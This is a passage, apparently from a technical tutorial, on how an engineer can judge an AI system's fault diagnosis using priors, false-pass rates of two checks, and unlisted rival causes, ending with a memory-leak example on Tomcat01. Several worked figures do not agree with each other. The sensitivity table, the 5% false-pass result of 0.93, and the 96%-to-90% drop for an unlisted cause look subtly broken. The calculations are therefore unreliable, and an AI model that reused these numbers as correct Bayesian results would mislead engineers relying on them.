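The prior of 0.3 is a guess, and the list of rivals includes only those the engineer thought of, so the calculated number can look more precise than it is. The engineer can try a range of guesses to see whether the decision changes.

| Prior probability of the answer | Probability after passing both checks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 |
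| 0.5 | 0.98 |

The decision changes at a prior of 0.25. The fault-diagnosis systems described in the first section solved between 10% and 44% of cases, so a pass would be enough to accept an answer from the best system but not from the weakest. An engineer who does not know which kind of AI they have needs a stricter check or should settle for less confidence.

Counting how many of the AI's earlier diagnoses were right would be better than relying on its stated confidence. In the study by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave true hypotheses higher probabilities than false ones. But half the hypotheses were true, and the models' probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%.

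The pass rates are also uncertain. The 0.5% for a failing disk assumes the two checks miss that fault independently. If a mild disk fault tends to pass both, the rate could be as high as 5%, which would make the probability after two passes 0.93. With a false-pass rate of 1.5% and a limit of 2.0%, the engineer would need about 2,000 staged faults to show at the 95% level that the rate is below the limit. Finding a check with a wider margin usually takes less work.

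Rivals that nobody listed are harder to deal with. Murphy's system adds candidates when the existing ones predict new results badly. In one run, it did this twice, and the second addition sharply reduced its error. In another example, after 15 experiments, it had still chosen a curve that levels off when the true one keeps rising. This approach also can't detect a rival that agrees with the answer on every experiment so far, because no prediction fails. In 7 of the 60 gene networks, the true fault had at least one alternative that no experiment available to the models could have distinguished from it.

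The engineer can still calculate how much an unlisted rival would matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an unlisted cause that would always pass both checks. The probability after a pass then falls from 96% to 90%, and even a check that rejected every listed rival could raise it only to 93%. To keep the probability at 95% or more with the current checks, the chance of such a cause would have to be below about 0.3%.

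A colleague might point out a rival explanation, that a program on Tomcat01 never releases the memory it has used. Adding memory would then solve the problem for only a few hours, until the program filled that too. The engineer can add this explanation to the list and extend the observation period in the pass criterion from an hour to several days.
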